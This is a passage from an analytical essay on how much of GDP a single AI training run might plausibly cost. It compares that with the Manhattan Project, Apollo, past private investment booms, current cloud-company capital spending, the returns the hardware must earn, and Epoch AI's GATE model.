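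Stine's total for Apollo comes from NASA's figures for each fiscal year's cost (fiscal years then ran from July to June). The last column divides each year's cost by US GDP in the same fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Apollo, billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.001 | Almost nothing |
| 1962 | 0.16 | 0.03% |
| 1963 | 0.62 | 0.10% |
| 1964 | 2.27 | 0.34% |
| 1965 | 2.61 | 0.37% |
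| 1966 | 2.97 | 0.38% |
| 1967 | 2.92 | 0.35% |
| 1968 | 2.56 | 0.28% |
| 1969 | 2.03 | 0.21% |
| 1970 | 1.69 | 0.16% |
| 1971 | 0.91 | 0.08% |
| 1972 | 0.60 | 0.05% |
| 1973 | 0.08 | 0.01% |

The yearly shares add up to 2.4 percent. Spending peaked three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969, because most of the money went to developing and building the rockets and spacecraft.

The Manhattan Project's accounts are rougher. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion and notes that the cost of each site in each year is apparently unknown. Spending peaked in 1944. By the middle of that year it had reached $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Twelve months at that pace would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.55 percent of 1944's GDP of about $220 billion. Stine's 0.4 percent implies about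 $0.9 billion, which is consistent with the monthly figure if the project kept up that pace for only part of the year.

A note to the table in the Congressional Research Service report gives 1946 as the peak year, which looks like a mistake, because by these totals only about $0.3 billion remained to be spent after 1945. Stine's shares also imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP in the peak year, which fits the war years. In the U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, public investment in 1943 is 70.7 percent of federal spending and 30.9 percent of GDP, so federal spending was about 44 percent of GDP.

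### Why the published shares disagree

Other writers give 0.9 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.7 or 0.8 percent for Apollo. They mostly start from the same accounts but divide different amounts by different years' output.

| Share | Amount | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 0.4% | About $0.9 billion, peak year | $220 billion, GDP in 1944 |
| Manhattan Project, 0.9% | $1.89 billion, total to the end of 1945 | $220 billion, GDP in 1944 |
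| Manhattan Project, 2% | $2 billion, total | $100 billion, GDP in 1940 |
| Apollo, 0.4% | $3.0 billion, peak year | $780 billion, GDP in fiscal 1966 |
| All of NASA, 0.7% | $5.9 billion, peak year | $815 billion, GDP in calendar 1966 |
| All of NASA, 0.8% | $5.9 billion, peak year | $780 billion, GDP in fiscal 1966 |

The 0.9 percent figure for the Manhattan Project comes from dividing several years of spending by one year of output. The choice of year matters because US GDP more than doubled between 1940 and 1944. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) puts the total at 2 percent of 1940 GDP or 1 percent of 1944 GDP. Cotra's figure of 1.7 percent matches $2.2 billion divided by 1941 GDP, about $129 billion. The total was close to 1 percent of annual GDP in the years when the government spent the money.

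The higher shares given for Apollo include all of NASA's other work. *Budget of NASA* puts the agency at roughly 4 percent of federal spending in the mid-1960s, nearly twice Apollo's share. Stine's report gives a lower figure for NASA's funding in 1966, $4.5 billion or 0.6 percent of GDP, which seems to cover only research and development. Apollo and the Manhattan Project had the same peak share when counted the same way, but Apollo looks twice as large if a reader takes Epoch AI's 0.8 percent for NASA as Apollo's own share.

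Apollo's total cost is also unsettled. NASA told Congress in 1973 that it was $25.4 billion, but Stine explains that analysts disagree about whether to include early studies and later uses of the same spacecraft. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, describes finding notes in NASA's archives from a meeting of cost estimators who had hoped to agree on a number. The notes call the data "extremely sketchy". The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* arrives at $28 billion for the whole lunar effort, including Project Gemini, the crewed flights that prepared for Apollo. An equal share of the 2020 economy would have been $717 billion by Dreier's calculation, or about 3.4 percent of that year's GDP.

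That helps to explain an error by Cotra, who puts Apollo's spending in its four peak years at 3.6 percent of one year's GDP. Apollo never exceeded 0.4 percent of GDP in any year, so it can't have spent more than 1.6 percent in four years. Even all of NASA, which peaked at 0.8 percent, can't have spent more than 3.2 percent. Her figure is close to the cost of the whole lunar effort over more than a decade. Apollo's four most expensive years came to about 1.4 percent.

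The correction makes her ceiling look higher relative to its precedents. The campus needed for a training run at that ceiling would cost at least 5.6 percent of GDP, more than twice Apollo's total cost by Stine's definition.

### When governments spend this much

Most large scientific projects cost far less than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) compares the two programmes with the best-known examples. The table converts the yearly costs of these projects to shares of US GDP in 2020, about $21 trillion, although several countries shared the cost of most of them.

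| Project | Cost per year | Duration | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory | Under $33 million | 19 years | 0.0002% |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years | 0.002% |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | $475 million | 10 years | 0.002% |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion | 12 years (projected) | 0.01% |
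| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years | 0.05–0.07% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | $80 billion (scaled to 2020) | 1 year | 0.4% |

Total costs show a similar gap. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which used these precedents to argue for more AI funding, puts the Human Genome Project at $2.7 billion and Apollo at $144 billion.

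Levin and Maas asked when a government might make an effort of this size to build AGI. They think it depends on two things, the first being whether more money would speed up progress. A field reaches what they call the "runway" once researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can break the remaining work into engineering problems, which many teams can work on in parallel. Before that point, extra money does little. They argue that if the US government had spent 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to build. By 1942 physicists could list the sub-problems, such as separating isotopes and shaping the explosives.

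The other part is strategic pressure. American leaders feared that a rival would build an atomic bomb or land on the Moon first. No government had that fear about the Large Hadron Collider, although engineers knew how to build it too.

Artemis, NASA's current effort to return astronauts to the Moon, supports this second part. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) compares the two programmes' costs. In 2025 dollars, Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing, and Artemis is on course to cost about $105 billion from 2017 to its own. Even if Artemis had spent all of that by the end of 2026, it would have averaged less than 0.04 percent of this year's GDP. The comparison is imperfect because Artemis could draw on 50 years of better technology and on what Apollo had already worked out, but a tenfold difference in the yearly burden is hard to explain by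 technology alone.

Stine's third case, energy research, suggests that a threat isn't enough either. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in his lifetime, apart from preventing war. Yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP. Stine points to two differences from the earlier programmes. The government wanted energy that was cheap, clean and secure all at once, while the earlier programmes each had a single goal. Private firms would also have to choose to buy the result, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing. Over 35 years, the energy programmes cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 they averaged $7 billion a year, which matches Apollo's average but was a smaller share of GDP because the economy had grown.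 Funding then fell quickly.

These cases make Levin and Maas's account plausible, but they are few, and it's easy to explain two successes in hindsight. Governments can also misjudge the runway. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, in which the US military's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI with a very primitive idea of what that would take.

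Levin and Maas's picture of AI is out of date. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and they took this as evidence that the field had not reached the "runway," the stage at which money buys progress. They also thought private funders effectively couldn't afford a Manhattan-scale effort. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is 0.15 percent of US GDP, more than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share, and it comes from one company that is mainly trying to sell a product. By Levin and Maas's own test, large laboratories now believe that money buys progress. Their account is still some guide to when a government would pay, but it can't be used to set a limit on company spending.

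### From two programmes to a ceiling

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they were unusually large and because they worked. That makes them a reasonable place to look for a maximum, but two cases can't show how much more a third project might spend. The US government funded both, so they are weak evidence of what a company, or a government with more control over its economy, would spend.

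The more serious problem with both yardsticks is that they measure what the government spent, which may be well below what it would have been willing to spend. The Manhattan Project was first estimated at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and it went ahead even though the final bill was 15 times that, or $2.2 billion. In February 1944 congressional leaders, who knew almost nothing about the work, gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a "blank check". The final bill reflected the cost of the plants and laboratories, and nothing suggests that $4 billion would have been too much. The country was then devoting over 40 percent of its GDP to defence, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020).

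The B-29 bomber programme, from the same war, cost more than the Manhattan Project. The United States built 3,970 B-29s at around $640,000 each, according to figures quoted in the comments on Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). That comes to about $2.5 billion, or 1.2 percent of 1944 GDP, excluding development costs. The money bought thousands of aircraft, so the programme was less unified than the bomb project, but a forecaster who used it as a yardstick would have had a precedent at least 15 percent larger.

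Apollo gives slightly better evidence of a limit, though its budget was also driven by what the engineers needed. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* recounts that the first projection was $10 billion and the next $13 billion, after which NASA's head, James Webb, told Congress to expect more than $20 billion. But politicians did worry about the price. Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, report that the cost at first put President Kennedy off, and that he later proposed going to the Moon jointly with the Soviet Union. They describe Apollo as a bubble, in which shared enthusiasm led people to take risks that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not have justified. If they are right, 0.4 percent was already more than sober planning would have allowed in peacetime, and the limit depended on the public mood, which could also push AI spending higher or cut it off early.

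The peak shares are also hard to compare with Cotra's ceiling because they measure spending per year, while the ceiling applies to a single run. A 100-day run that cost one percent of GDP would use resources at a yearly rate of 3.65 percent of GDP, about nine times the peak rate of either programme. The table shows what a run would cost if it used resources at the same rate as one of the precedents.

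| Yearly rate | 100-day run | 8.6-month run | 16-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of GDP (Manhattan Project, or Apollo alone) | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.53% |
| 0.8% of GDP (all of NASA) | 0.22% | 0.57% | 1.07% |

Only the most generous combination reaches one percent. The 16-month figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which projected that the largest runs could last that long in 2030 if they kept getting longer at the recent pace. The paper noted that this would be longer than the best length for a run, which Epoch AI now puts at 8.6 months. At this year's GDP, the range for runs of up to 8.6 months is $36 billion to $187 billion.

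Stockpiling chips before the run would make little difference. If a government spent 0.4 percent of GDP a year on chips for four years, and each chip lasted four years, its hardware would end up losing value at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. It could spend more on a single run only by wearing out the chips faster.

One could object that the programmes' costs should be compared with the price of the hardware, because the programmes also spent most of their money on things they needed before they could produce anything. That is a good objection for the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein shows that 73 percent of the money to the end of 1945 went on plant and 27 percent on operations. Around 80 percent of the total went on producing uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. The factories outlasted the war and passed to a civilian agency,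 much as a data centre outlasts a training run.

On that basis, AI is already closer to the precedents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system of 2030 would have about $200 billion of hardware in a facility costing another $90 billion. The total is 0.9 percent of this year's US GDP, and the Manhattan Project had cost roughly the same share of 1944's GDP by the end of 1945. A 100-day run would use up only about 7 percent of the system's price, or 0.06 percent of GDP. A forecaster using the Manhattan Project as a yardstick should therefore cap the price of the cluster at about one percent of GDP and set a much lower cap on the amortised cost of the run.

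In Cotra's defence, her one percent limit already rounds up. It is two and a half times the peak yearly share of either programme and a quarter above NASA's peak share. She rounded up deliberately, but how far to round up is a judgement that can't be derived from the precedents. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* cites the same two programmes but proposes that countries spend about one percent of GDP every year for a decade, for a total ten times Cotra's limit.

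The better defence is that nothing else matches a training run as closely. War spending serves thousands of separate aims, and a railway boom combines the decisions of many firms and investors, but the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one buyer in a hurry to reach one technical goal. By Stine's criteria, a government that wanted AGI for its own use and believed a rival was close to building it would resemble the buyer of the 1940s or 1960s quite closely, and a sensible first guess at its yearly budget would be between 0.4 and 1 percent of GDP. A company that has to sell what it builds is more like the energy programmes in this respect. Its spending limit depends on customers and investors, and neither project provides evidence about them.

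## Private investment booms and the AI build-out

Private investors have several times put more than 1 percent of a country's GDP a year into one technology, so that share is not a general limit. Investment in American railroads exceeded 2 percent of GDP a year for about two decades, and AI investment has now passed 1 percent of US GDP. But these totals cover whole industries with many owners and millions of customers, whereas a training run is one project with one buyer.

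### Railroads, electricity and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the AI build-out with earlier American booms. The railroad and telecom averages in the table come from the September version of his paper, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The electricity and highway averages come from his March 2026 draft. The last column multiplies each average by the number of years.

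| Boom | Years | Average investment a year, share of US GDP | Total, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | 47% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 9% |
| AI (projection) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | 29% |

AI has the highest yearly average, but the railroad boom lasted more than twice as long and took a larger share of output in total. The AI row is a forecast, while the other rows describe past booms.

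Some of this money was public. The government paid for the interstate highways. It also helped finance the transcontinental railroads, at first to keep California in the Union during the Civil War, as the historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson. Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison also includes canals, which he ranks below railroads. American states paid for most of the canals, and several defaulted in the early 1840s, so canals are a poor precedent for private investors.

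These averages are imprecise. In an October interview reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that the historical figures use different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His telecom average for the same eight years rose from 0.8 percent in the first draft to 1.10 percent in the second. Nineteenth-century GDP is also uncertain, because the official US series begins in 1929 and economic historians have had to reconstruct earlier output from censuses and other incomplete records. If output in the 1870s and 1880s was 20 percent higher or lower than they estimate, the railroad average could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.8 percent. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, gives a similar range of 2 to 3 percent for the railroad boom of the 1870s.

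Spending at the peak of a boom could be far above the average. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), put spending on AI data centres, as a share of GDP, at around 20 percent of the railroad peak. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts AI spending in 2025 at about 1.2 percent of US GDP, which implies a railroad peak of about 6 percent. This inference is rough, because Kedrosky also mentions an estimate of 2 percent for AI. Investment during Britain's Railway Mania was roughly 7 percent of GDP in 1847. The telecom boom peaked at only about 1.5 percent, according to Wachter and Wachter.

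Some accounts of the AI boom mix up peaks and averages. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh projected 2.8 percent for AI. An article from Columbia Business School describes that figure as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but his draft compares averages. Even his newer figure of 3.63 percent is probably well below the railroad peak.

### How the booms ended

Most of these booms ended badly for their investors. British railway shares began to fall in late 1845, but construction spending rose for two more years because companies had already committed to their lines. American railroads relied heavily on bonds. In the 1870s a financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell, leaving more railroad bonds on the market than buyers would take. Railroad building later recovered, but more busts followed.

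Telecom companies had about $1 trillion of debt when their boom collapsed. Twenty-three of them went bankrupt. The last was WorldCom, whose 2002 bankruptcy was then the largest in US history.

The electrification boom ended more slowly, as American utilities kept building until the Depression. But investors didn't get most of the benefit. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* explains that utilities sold electricity at regulated rates, so they couldn't charge more to the factories that gained most from it.

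The best comparison for more recent booms is *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper on booms in oil, mining, property and computing since the 1970s. GDP growth averaged over one percentage point less in the year after a boom than during it, and the paper found little evidence that these booms raised growth over the following five years. The booms in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining from 2005 to 2012 were over five times as large relative to GDP as the AI boom was in mid-2025. However, the Japanese figure covers all private non-residential investment, so it is a poor guide to how much investment one technology can attract.

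In the historical booms, investment rose well above its average and then fell. Timeline models with a spending ceiling don't include this rise and fall. In Cotra's and Davidson's models, spending rises to a fixed share of output and then grows with the economy. If AI follows the historical booms, AI spending's share of output could exceed a model's ceiling for a few years and then drop far below it.

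### How the $10.3 trillion estimate works

Van Nieuwerburgh starts from his figure of $41 billion per gigawatt for an AI campus. About $28 billion of that is for computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for extra power infrastructure.

He then estimates how much data centre capacity American developers will complete. His model includes about 527 gigawatts of projects. Of these, 183 gigawatts open between 2025 and 2032, 117 gigawatts open later, and developers never finish the other 227. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity that opens by 2032 costs $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion of his $10.3 trillion would then be spending by 2032 on projects that open later, a little under 60 percent of their full cost.

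Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the average at 3.63 percent of US GDP. If the United States keeps its present share of world output, that is about 0.9 percent of GWP.

Van Nieuwerburgh's result depends a lot on how he treats unfinished projects. In March, he multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same cost per gigawatt and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP. By September he expected slightly less capacity to open by 2032, but his total was a quarter higher because he had added spending on campuses that would open later. Both methods are reasonable, but the first gives the cost of the capacity that people can use by 2032, while the second gives the money investors have to provide by then.

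Most of the spending in Van Nieuwerburgh's total is still to come. The five largest American spenders invested a little over $400 billion in 2025, and he projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Even if all of that counted towards his total, investment would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032 to reach it, almost twice the level projected for 2026.

Electricity is one reason to think the estimate is too high. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses about as much power as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would use as much as 155 million households, more than the country has. Getting a grid connection, transmission access and permits can take several years. He already assumes that developers abandon 43 percent of the capacity in his model, above the historical rate of about a third for data centre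 projects. But the historical rate comes from a much smaller industry, which put less strain on the grid. Each 10 gigawatts that developers fail to build would cut the total by $410 billion and the yearly average by 0.14 percentage points.

Politics could also stop projects. In November, EconoTimes reported that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wanted a pause on new data centre construction.

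The cost of $41 billion per gigawatt may be too high for some of the capacity, because it is for a campus full of AI chips. Companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud services, which need less expensive equipment. If that equipment cost half as much, a gigawatt of cloud capacity would cost $27 billion.

Demand is the largest uncertainty. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," and he expects prices to collapse when that happens (Brown 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). His central estimate still has heavy investment continuing through 2032. If the glut comes in 2028 or 2029, developers will probably cancel more projects than he assumes.

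The estimate could also be too low, because equipment prices are rising and multiplying new capacity by its initial cost leaves out the cost of replacing old chips. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, so much of what it installed in 2025 and 2026 will need replacing by 2032. If all 183 gigawatts had equipment with that lifetime, replacing it at today's prices would cost about $850 billion a year, or 2.6 percent of this year's US GDP. Railway track, by contrast, stays useful for decades after investors stop paying for more. An AI industry of this size would have to keep spending more than American railroads did just to maintain its capacity.

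### What companies are spending now

Wachter and Wachter follow five firms, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital expenditure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026 they forecast $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4 percent of US GDP, and $1.09 trillion for 2027, or 3.4 percent. They based the 2027 figure on their own reading of contracts and company statements because none of the firms had given formal guidance for that year.

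Results from the third quarter of 2026 fit that forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720 billion to $740 billion, slightly below the top of July's range because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion after delays in capacity it was getting from other companies. Early statements about 2027 point to further increases, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Google alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which makes a sudden stop less likely, though the commitments cover several years and include energy.

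The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce forecast in October that the nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and 60 percent more than that in 2027. It had previously forecast 50 percent growth for 2027. The table compares all these amounts with output in 2026.

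| Capital expenditure | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | 0.56–0.58% |
| Nine cloud companies, 2026 | $957 billion | 2.9% | 0.75% |
| Nine cloud companies, 2027 | $1.53 trillion | 4.7% | 1.2% |

If TrendForce is right, the nine companies' spending will pass one percent of world output in 2027. It would still be above 1.1 percent if world output grew by 5 percent in dollar terms before then.

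Some of the increase comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow by about 92 percent in 2027 but shipments by only about 36 percent, so revenue per server would rise by about 40 percent. Part of this rise is because newer systems do more computation, but TrendForce also points to shortages, especially of memory, and to suppliers asking for payment in advance. A forecaster who converts this spending into FLOP at 2026 prices could therefore overestimate how much compute it buys.

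Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of investment in AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that it includes spending unrelated to AI and misses data centres that companies lease from others. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses and delivery networks, and only $51 billion of its $79 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Wachter and Wachter's group of five companies also excludes xAI and four smaller data centre owners, whose spending they put at about $38 billion in 2025.

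Location matters as well, because the companies report worldwide spending. Dividing that by US GDP makes the American boom look larger than it is. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of this kind of investment happens in the United States. A rough correction to Wachter and Wachter's totals is to subtract the $155 billion that the five firms were already spending in 2022, then take 70 percent of the rest:

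2025: ($381 billion − $155 billion) × 0.7 = $158 billion, or 0.5 percent of US GDP

2026: ($755 billion − $155 billion) × 0.7 = $420 billion, or 1.3 percent of US GDP

The result for 2025 matches the 0.5 percent that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for American data centres from national statistics. The match is partly luck, because the correction ignores leased capacity and smaller companies. The fund manager Vanguard provides a check for 2026. It finds that AI investment as a share of GDP was about 1.1 percentage points higher between three and four years into the boom than at the start. This rise was generally steeper than in the four earlier cycles Vanguard compares.

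On this basis, American investment in AI is a little over one percent of GDP in 2026. That is close to the peak of the telecom boom but not clearly above it, as it would be if the uncorrected figure of 2.4 percent were right. Investment is also growing quickly. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues cited forecasts that data centre spending would reach 0.8 to 1.3 percent of GDP within five years, and that spending has probably reached the top of the range already.

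### From an industry to one training run

Earlier booms show that an economy can move more than one percent of its output into a single technology, which disproves one argument for a low ceiling. They give much less support to the idea that one training run could cost that much. Most of the money in these booms paid for things that customers could use separately. A railroad could carry freight on its first finished stretch while workers were still laying the rest. A cloud company can rent out a data centre as soon as it opens, and if one customer fails, it can rent the same chips to another. A training run earns nothing until the model is ready, and if the model disappoints, the developer can't recover the computing time.

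When investment is spread over many projects, investors decide separately, so the industry's total can still reach one percent of GDP even if some of them are wrong or refuse to take part. A training run at the ceiling requires one developer to decide that a single model is worth the whole amount.

Amazon is the closest to a single buyer on this scale. Its capital expenditure for 2026 is 0.67 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. A private company can therefore spend a larger share of GDP in a single year than the precedents behind Cotra's ceiling. But Amazon is paying for warehouses and for data centres that serve many businesses, including several AI developers. The most expensive training run of 2026 probably cost $1 billion to $2 billion, or 0.1 to 0.2 percent of what the nine cloud companies are spending.

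Industry investment limits how large a run can be. If a run can use at most 10 percent of a year's world compute, Davidson's practical limit, then a run costing one percent of US GDP, or $326 billion, requires the world to spend about $3.3 trillion a year on compute. That is a little over twice TrendForce's forecast for 2027 and about 2.5 percent of GWP. A run costing one percent of GWP requires $12.8 trillion a year, more than eight times the forecast. These multiples are probably too low, because capital expenditure includes things other than compute and, while the industry is growing, exceeds the value of the hardware the industry uses up each year.

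Cotra's ceiling therefore implies that the world would spend about the same share of its output on compute as American railroads averaged, though that was a share of only one country's output. Davidson's requires 10 percent of world output, a larger share than Britain or the United States spent on railways at the peak of their booms. He assumed that AI would by then do much of the work people do now. Without a change on that scale, the history of private investment gives little reason to expect a training run costing one percent of GWP.

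## What expected return would justify the spending

A firm should keep buying AI hardware as long as the last dollar earns more than investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, and it has no particular reason to stop at one percent of world output. Cotra considered a limit based on expected profit possible. At ordinary rates of return, hardware costing one percent of world output would have to earn about $400 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of what the world's workers earn. AI that could do much of their work would easily be worth that, but its developer might collect only a small part of the value.

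### What the hardware has to earn

If hardware lasts n years and investors want a return of r a year, the income it needs is the same as the yearly payment on a loan:

required yearly income = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

One percent of this year's GWP is $1.28 trillion. If that is spent on hardware that lasts four years, the hardware must bring in $404 billion a year after running costs to earn a 10 percent return. If labour earns half of GWP, or $64 trillion, the required income is 0.63 percent of labour income. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's labour pay at about $50 trillion, which would raise the share to 0.8 percent.

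The table shows how the required income depends on the life of the chips and the return.

| Useful life | 10% return | 15% return | 25% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $515 billion | $561 billion | $656 billion |
| 4 years | $404 billion | $448 billion | $542 billion |
| 6 years | $294 billion | $338 billion | $434 billion |

These ranges are realistic. The graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a study that Epoch AI uses. Google expects its servers to last six years. Wachter and Wachter assume a 15 percent return for AI investment and cite a range of 10 to 25 percent. Even the worst combination in the table is only about one percent of labour income.

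The chance of failure and the share of the value that the developer keeps can matter much more:

value AI must create = required income ÷ (chance of success × share kept)

If the project has an even chance of working and the developer keeps a fifth of the value, AI must create $4 trillion a year, or 6.3 percent of labour income. (It would be double counting to use the 25 percent return here as well, since investors ask for high returns partly to cover failures.)

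In a widely quoted J.P. Morgan estimate, *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) says that a 10 percent return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year. *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns* puts that investment at more than $5 trillion over five years. The revenue figure looks much easier to reach, but by the formula above it gives a 10 percent return on $5 trillion only if the assets keep earning for about 15 years. With a four-year life, they would need to earn about $1.6 trillion a year. If buildings and power lines make up a third of the cost and last 20 years, while the rest lasts four, the requirement is still almost $1.3 trillion a year.

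A developer that could build a cluster for $128 billion should judge spending ten times as much by the return on the extra money, rather than by whether the whole purchase breaks even. The extra $1.15 trillion has to bring in an extra $363 billion a year, however profitable the first $128 billion would have been.

If developers could collect a tenth of the world's labour income, $6.4 trillion a year, then by the same formula that income would justify spending about $20 trillion on hardware, or 16 percent of GWP. So anyone who expects AI to do most human work soon, and its owners to be paid for it, has no economic reason to limit spending to one percent.

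### The investment GATE calls optimal

Epoch AI's *GATE* carries that reasoning through a whole simulated economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research on chips and on algorithms. The planner tries to make this sum over all future years as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is how much people discount the future, g is population growth, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and much more later. The only cap on spending is that consumption plus all investment can't exceed output.

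AI hardware adds to a stock of compute that wears out at 30 percent a year. The planner splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. The share of the world's work that AI can do depends on C, the effective compute in the largest training run plus an allowance for letting the AI compute for longer on each task:

share automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log C₁ − log C₀)

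The share starts at s, begins to rise when C reaches C₀, and reaches 100 percent at C₁. The default for C₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, taken from Cotra's report, so GATE inherits the uncertainty of her estimate. Output then follows from labour, capital and land:

output = A × labour^(1−α−μ) × capital^α × land^μ

Labour includes "digital workers", meaning AI systems that do the automated tasks. Tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't yet do limit how much the others add to output. As AI takes over more tasks, output grows and the planner has more to invest.

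In the default run of *GATE*, which Epoch AI launched in March 2025, AI spending immediately reached 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put optimal spending for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The nine largest cloud companies are spending 0.75 percent of world output this year, and not all of that is for AI.

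Much of GATE's enormous budget goes to overcoming bottlenecks. With the default settings, the cost of adding chips rises with roughly the fourth power of how fast the stock grows. According to the launch post, investment in compute may rise about 50-fold, but by that formula 50 times the money buys only about three times as many chips a year. The model's planner pays this much because reaching full automation a little sooner is worth so much.

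Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the number down by first assuming that society gets much less from research than it puts in, to mimic firms that can't profit from discoveries others copy. The initial investment barely changed. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and investment fell to about 15 percent of GWP, still 20 times what the cloud companies are spending.

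The first of those results applies less to real developers than it seems to, because the adjustment covers only research spending and the planner still collects everything that AI produces once it is running. A company that has to cut its prices because a rival offers a similar product also earns less from its chips, and GATE has no setting for that.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected to the planner for a related reason. Firms might invest less than a planner because others benefit from their research, or more because they want a stronger claim on future monopoly profits. Firms also ignore the harm AI might do to others, such as making dangerous weapons easier to obtain, so society could be better off spending less than GATE's optimum. Golub's main technical complaint was that GATE holds constant how much humans and AI complement each other, though this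 will probably change as AI improves.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained in another review for Epoch AI that GATE was too cautious. He thought it rested on "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and he couldn't tell how it handled AI speeding up research or the building of chip factories. Its 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He also noted that GATE has no separate budget for experiment compute, although he believed that more compute went to research than to training or useful work. This omission is serious for anyone using GATE to estimate a spending limit for one training run, since final runs are a small part of what developers spend.

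If Greenblatt is right, AI is worth more than GATE assumes, but faster software progress could make some of the hardware unnecessary, so the effect on optimal spending is unclear.

GATE's default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027 astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about the model. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. They suggest that investors may spend less than the model implies because they fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or expect the world to stay normal. They admit they can't identify the main reason, but think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A simpler explanation is that the default model assumes a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do every job, which no real investor is. GATE is good evidence that the value of full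 automation could justify spending far more than one percent of GWP, but it doesn't reliably predict actual spending.

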